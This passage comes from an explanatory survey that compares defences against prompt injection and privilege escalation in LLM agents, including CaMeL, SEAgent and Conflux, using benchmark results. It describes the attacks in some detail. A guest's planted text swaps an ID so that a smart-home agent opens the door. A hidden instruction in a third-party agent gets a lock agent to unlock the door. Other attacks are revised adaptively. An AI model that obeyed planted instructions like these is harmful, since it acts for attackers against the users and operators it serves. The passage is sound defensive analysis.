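| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL separately, every successful attack used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, so this test can't show what CaMeL adds to it. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general immunity.

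The researchers measured the effect on task completion using 112 workplace tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

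CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than prompt-based defences and filters, because the model writes long programs, may have to rewrite them after errors, and makes extra calls to the quarantined model.

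### A guest at the front door

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier defences in a simulated smart home. The home's agent takes requests from the owner and guests. It can store and read messages, open the front door, and grant other people access. A guest, who may leave messages but not open the door, tries to use the agent to get in.

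Ji and colleagues tested their attack against SecAlign, which trains a model not to follow instructions in outside data. They combined the owner's request to read some messages with the guest's instruction to open the door. They report that the attack remained highly feasible but give no success rate. Their description suggests that both texts went into the input for trusted instructions. If so, the guest's instruction was not marked as outside data, and SecAlign's training did not apply to it.

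IsolateGPT plans the work in a central hub and gives each application its own isolated component. It raises an alert when a component tries to use a tool outside the plan. When the guest's text was planted in a database that the hub consulted, the hub itself opened the door. In another version of the attack, the hub was unaffected, but it gave an intermediate step to a component without proper permission checks, and that component opened the door. In a larger test of planted database text, attacks succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases through the hub and in 3% to 6% through the components.

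The owner asked the agent to grant access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but the guest's text replaced the daughter's ID with the guest's own, so CaMeL let the guest in while following its plan. Ji and colleagues mention no policy on the door tool. A policy that asked the owner to confirm any ID taken from a message could have stopped the attack if the owner noticed the wrong ID.

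These attacks show that an attacker who controls a value the agent uses can do as much damage as one who adds a step. The attacks work through a guest's text that reaches the owner's request, or through material the agent reads for the owner. They do not test what happens when a guest directly asks the agent to open the door, as a dishonest customer might ask the shop's agent for a stranger's order.

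### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control. Central rules decide what programs may do, and the programs can't change those rules. The operator first labels every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output may be private or untrustworthy. Agents and databases get simpler labels.

As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it decides what to do without using a language model, by searching the graph for paths that match a rule. One rule denies any write or execute call of moderate or high sensitivity if an untrustworthy external source comes earlier on the path. Under other rules, SEAgent can ask the user or explicitly allow the call. If no rule matches, the call runs.

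The graph also covers conversations between agents. Ji and colleagues installed a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to have a smart-lock agent unlock the front door. The search agent had no access to the lock, but in an unprotected system the lock agent carried out the request. SEAgent blocked the call because the path started at an unverified agent.

In tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent, another collection of planted instructions. The attacks did not target SEAgent's labels, which OpenAI's o1 model proposed and people corrected. The model and the human reviewers agreed closely overall but less well on sensitivity. For example, o1 gave a low sensitivity rating to a tool that opens web addresses, although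 the tool can lead to phishing pages. A mistake like that could let an attack through.

On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool use, SEAgent blocked 5.1% of harmless tasks with three or more tools and none with fewer. Its tool calls were correct slightly more often than the unprotected agent's in tasks with one tool or at least three, but less often in two-tool tasks (71.3% against 79.3%). A version with SEAgent's memory component averaged 68.3% correct, compared with 73.0% without protection, and took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 on one-tool tasks. In a separate test of agent teams, the rule-checking software added less than a hundredth of a second.

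The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other tasks. Ji and colleagues measured it on API-Bank, whereas many ordinary AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on something it has just read. In the smart home, the rule on external sources could block the guest's hijacked ID, but if the message tool were labeled untrustworthy, the rule would also block the owner's legitimate request to admit the daughter.

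Ji and colleagues include malicious users in SEAgent's threat model. They give every user a separate context, graph and memory to keep one user's text from influencing another's session. They argue for this protection but did not test it. It also leaves a gap, because the rules can refer to tools, agents and databases but not to users. If a guest asks the agent in their own session to open the door, and that agent has the door tool, none of the published rules applies and the call runs by default. The operator has to remove the tool from guests' sessions or make the lock check who is asking.

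### Conflux

Conflux identifies every person who influenced an action and requires all of them to have permission for it. Let D be the set of people whose information influenced a call, and let Auth(u) be the set of actions that person u may take. The allowed actions are those that everyone in D may take:

Allowed(D) = ⋂ Auth(u), over every u in D

If an attacker influenced the call and the records show it, the attacker is in D, so the attacker could already take every allowed action. The attacker's gain, as defined earlier, is then empty, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

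Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an employee, Ava, who asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report by her colleague Ben. The system, Conflux, keeps a list of the people involved, which starts with Ava and adds Ben when the agent reads his report. When the model proposes the update, Conflux looks up both people in the organisation's existing access-control system and approves the update only if both are allowed to make it. It repeats the check immediately before the action runs, in case the permissions have changed. It refuses the action if it can't identify who wrote something the agent read.

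The rule works without having to recognise an attack. If Ava's agent reads a web page containing an instruction to create a calendar event, the page's author joins D. That author isn't allowed to create events in Ava's calendar, so Conflux denies the call.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action escalates privilege if the software checks every action, identifies everyone who influenced it, applies the rule correctly, repeats the check at the moment of execution, and blocks the action when an author is unknown. The proof follows the agent step by step. Reading can add people to D but never remove them, so when an action runs, D contains everyone who influenced it, and the software has confirmed under the rule that each of them may take it.

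The hardest assumption to meet is that the system records influence accurately. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, D omits the stranger. An attacker who runs a mail gateway could also forward one honest message and hold back another that contradicts it. The records would then name the honest sender but not the attacker, whose choice changed what the agent did.

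The proof also covers less than the shop needs, because it deals only with kinds of action. A customer who may request refunds passes the basic check for any refund, so a separate check on the details has to reject a refund for order 8123 if that order belongs to someone else. The proof doesn't cover reading data or sending messages, which Conflux handles with further rules.

The main rule can also block legitimate work. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a lost parcel and the agent reads the carrier's record to confirm the loss. The carrier is now in D but isn't permitted to issue refunds, so the rule blocks the refund. The shop could give the carrier that permission, but an attacker who took over the carrier's account would then have it too. The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by finishing one person's task before reading another's document, but not when a single action needs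 information from both.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have not measured Conflux on agents that change anything. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so they give no figures for blocked attacks, completed tasks or added time. They did compare three ways of recording influence in 351 artificial cases without a language model:

| People whose permissions the rule checks | Legitimate cases completed | Vulnerable cases where the attack went through |
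|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

In the remaining 95 cases, refusing was correct. The results in the table depend heavily on good records, since guessing too broadly blocked 35 legitimate cases. A real agent would probably block more, because its model could also fail or give up after a refusal. A companion program explored every possible behaviour of five small simulated systems and found no violation, but it ran out of time on nine of twelve larger simulations.

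### Whom each design assumes hostile

A defence can work as intended and still fail to stop an attacker, because its designers assumed that person was honest. The last column of the table covers a customer who jailbreaks the agent in their own session.

| Measure | Who may be hostile | What it trusts | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's identity with row rules | The user | The login system and the access rules | Limits the customer to their own rows |
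| PFI | Authors of outside content | The user's request and the tools' code | None, because the trusted agent obeys the customer |
| CaMeL | Authors of outside content | The user's request and the tools' code | None from the fixed plan; a policy could block some calls |
| SEAgent | Authors of outside content, third-party agents and malicious users | The tools' code and the labels | Separates the customer from other users, but the published rules don't limit the customer's own requests |
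| Conflux | Anyone, including the user | The access rules, the authorship records and the checking software | Blocks kinds of action that the customer may not take |

PFI and CaMeL are designed to protect the user, which makes sense for a personal assistant because its user normally owns the data. In the shop, the user is a customer, and both designs would trust the customer's message and build their plans from it. A request for every customer's address would produce a plan to fetch them all. The zeros in their tests therefore don't apply to a jailbreak typed into the shop's chat window.

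The shop can run calls under the customer's identity to limit what the customer can do, and add PFI or CaMeL to limit what a stranger can do by writing a delivery note. Conflux covers both cases with one rule, but it has the least evidence that an agent using it can still do useful work.

### Objections

Many people find access rules hard to write. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system and is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Three systems are meant to reduce this work. PFI lets tool developers declare which data and operations are safe, SEAgent uses a model to draft labels, and Conflux relies on permissions the organisation already maintains.

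Existing permissions may be wrong, though, and Conflux would still enforce them. Setting the right permissions is easier for a business with clear rules. The shop already knows who placed each order and when a refund needs approval, so its developers mainly have to put those rules in the database and the payment service. A general assistant that handles email, files and purchases has no such short list of rules.

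Others object that an agent is useful because it has broad access and can work out what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever a document asked. Such requests are common and the hardest to protect, because software can't easily separate the intended actions from the attacker's when the user hasn't specified any.

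Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with attacks that a language model revised after each result. PIGuard, a classifier, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Some defences that limit an agent's actions held up better. Of five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts tool calls to those the user's request justifies, also withstood the revised ones. An agent can therefore have broad access without always being allowed to take every action, but restricting it in this way requires a clear request. Restrictions also seem to be causing fewer task failures, since CaMeL caused fewer for the strongest models than for the average model.

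Shared memory makes it harder to tell whose text influenced a tool call. If the shop's agent saves notes from one customer's conversation and loads them into another's, an attacker can plant instructions that the agent reads while serving someone else. Ji and colleagues describe two ways that tracking sources can go wrong. Software that keeps a record of every past source may block an unrelated request because of an earlier, harmless web search. But if the software deletes those records while the text stays in the model's context, an instruction planted earlier can take effect unnoticed.

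SEAgent clears both after each request. A separate model then selects the stored items that matter for the next request, and the software restores each item with its source. Conflux likewise records who wrote any text it stores. A summary of many customers' conversations would then list all of those customers as authors, and the agent could do only what every one of them is allowed to do, which might be almost nothing. It is simpler for the shop to keep a separate memory for each customer, and it would lose little by doing so, because one customer's complaints seldom help with another's parcel.

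Finally, an attacker can misuse actions that the rules permit. The supervisor who looks up a former partner's deliveries, for example, would pass every check on identity and authorship. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt acknowledge that their rule doesn't stop people from using authority they already have, and they leave collusion between two authorised people as a separate problem.

Software can limit the damage by capping refunds or the number of records a supervisor may open in a day, and by sending unusual cases to another person. Some misuse will still look like normal work, so the model's own refusals remain useful.
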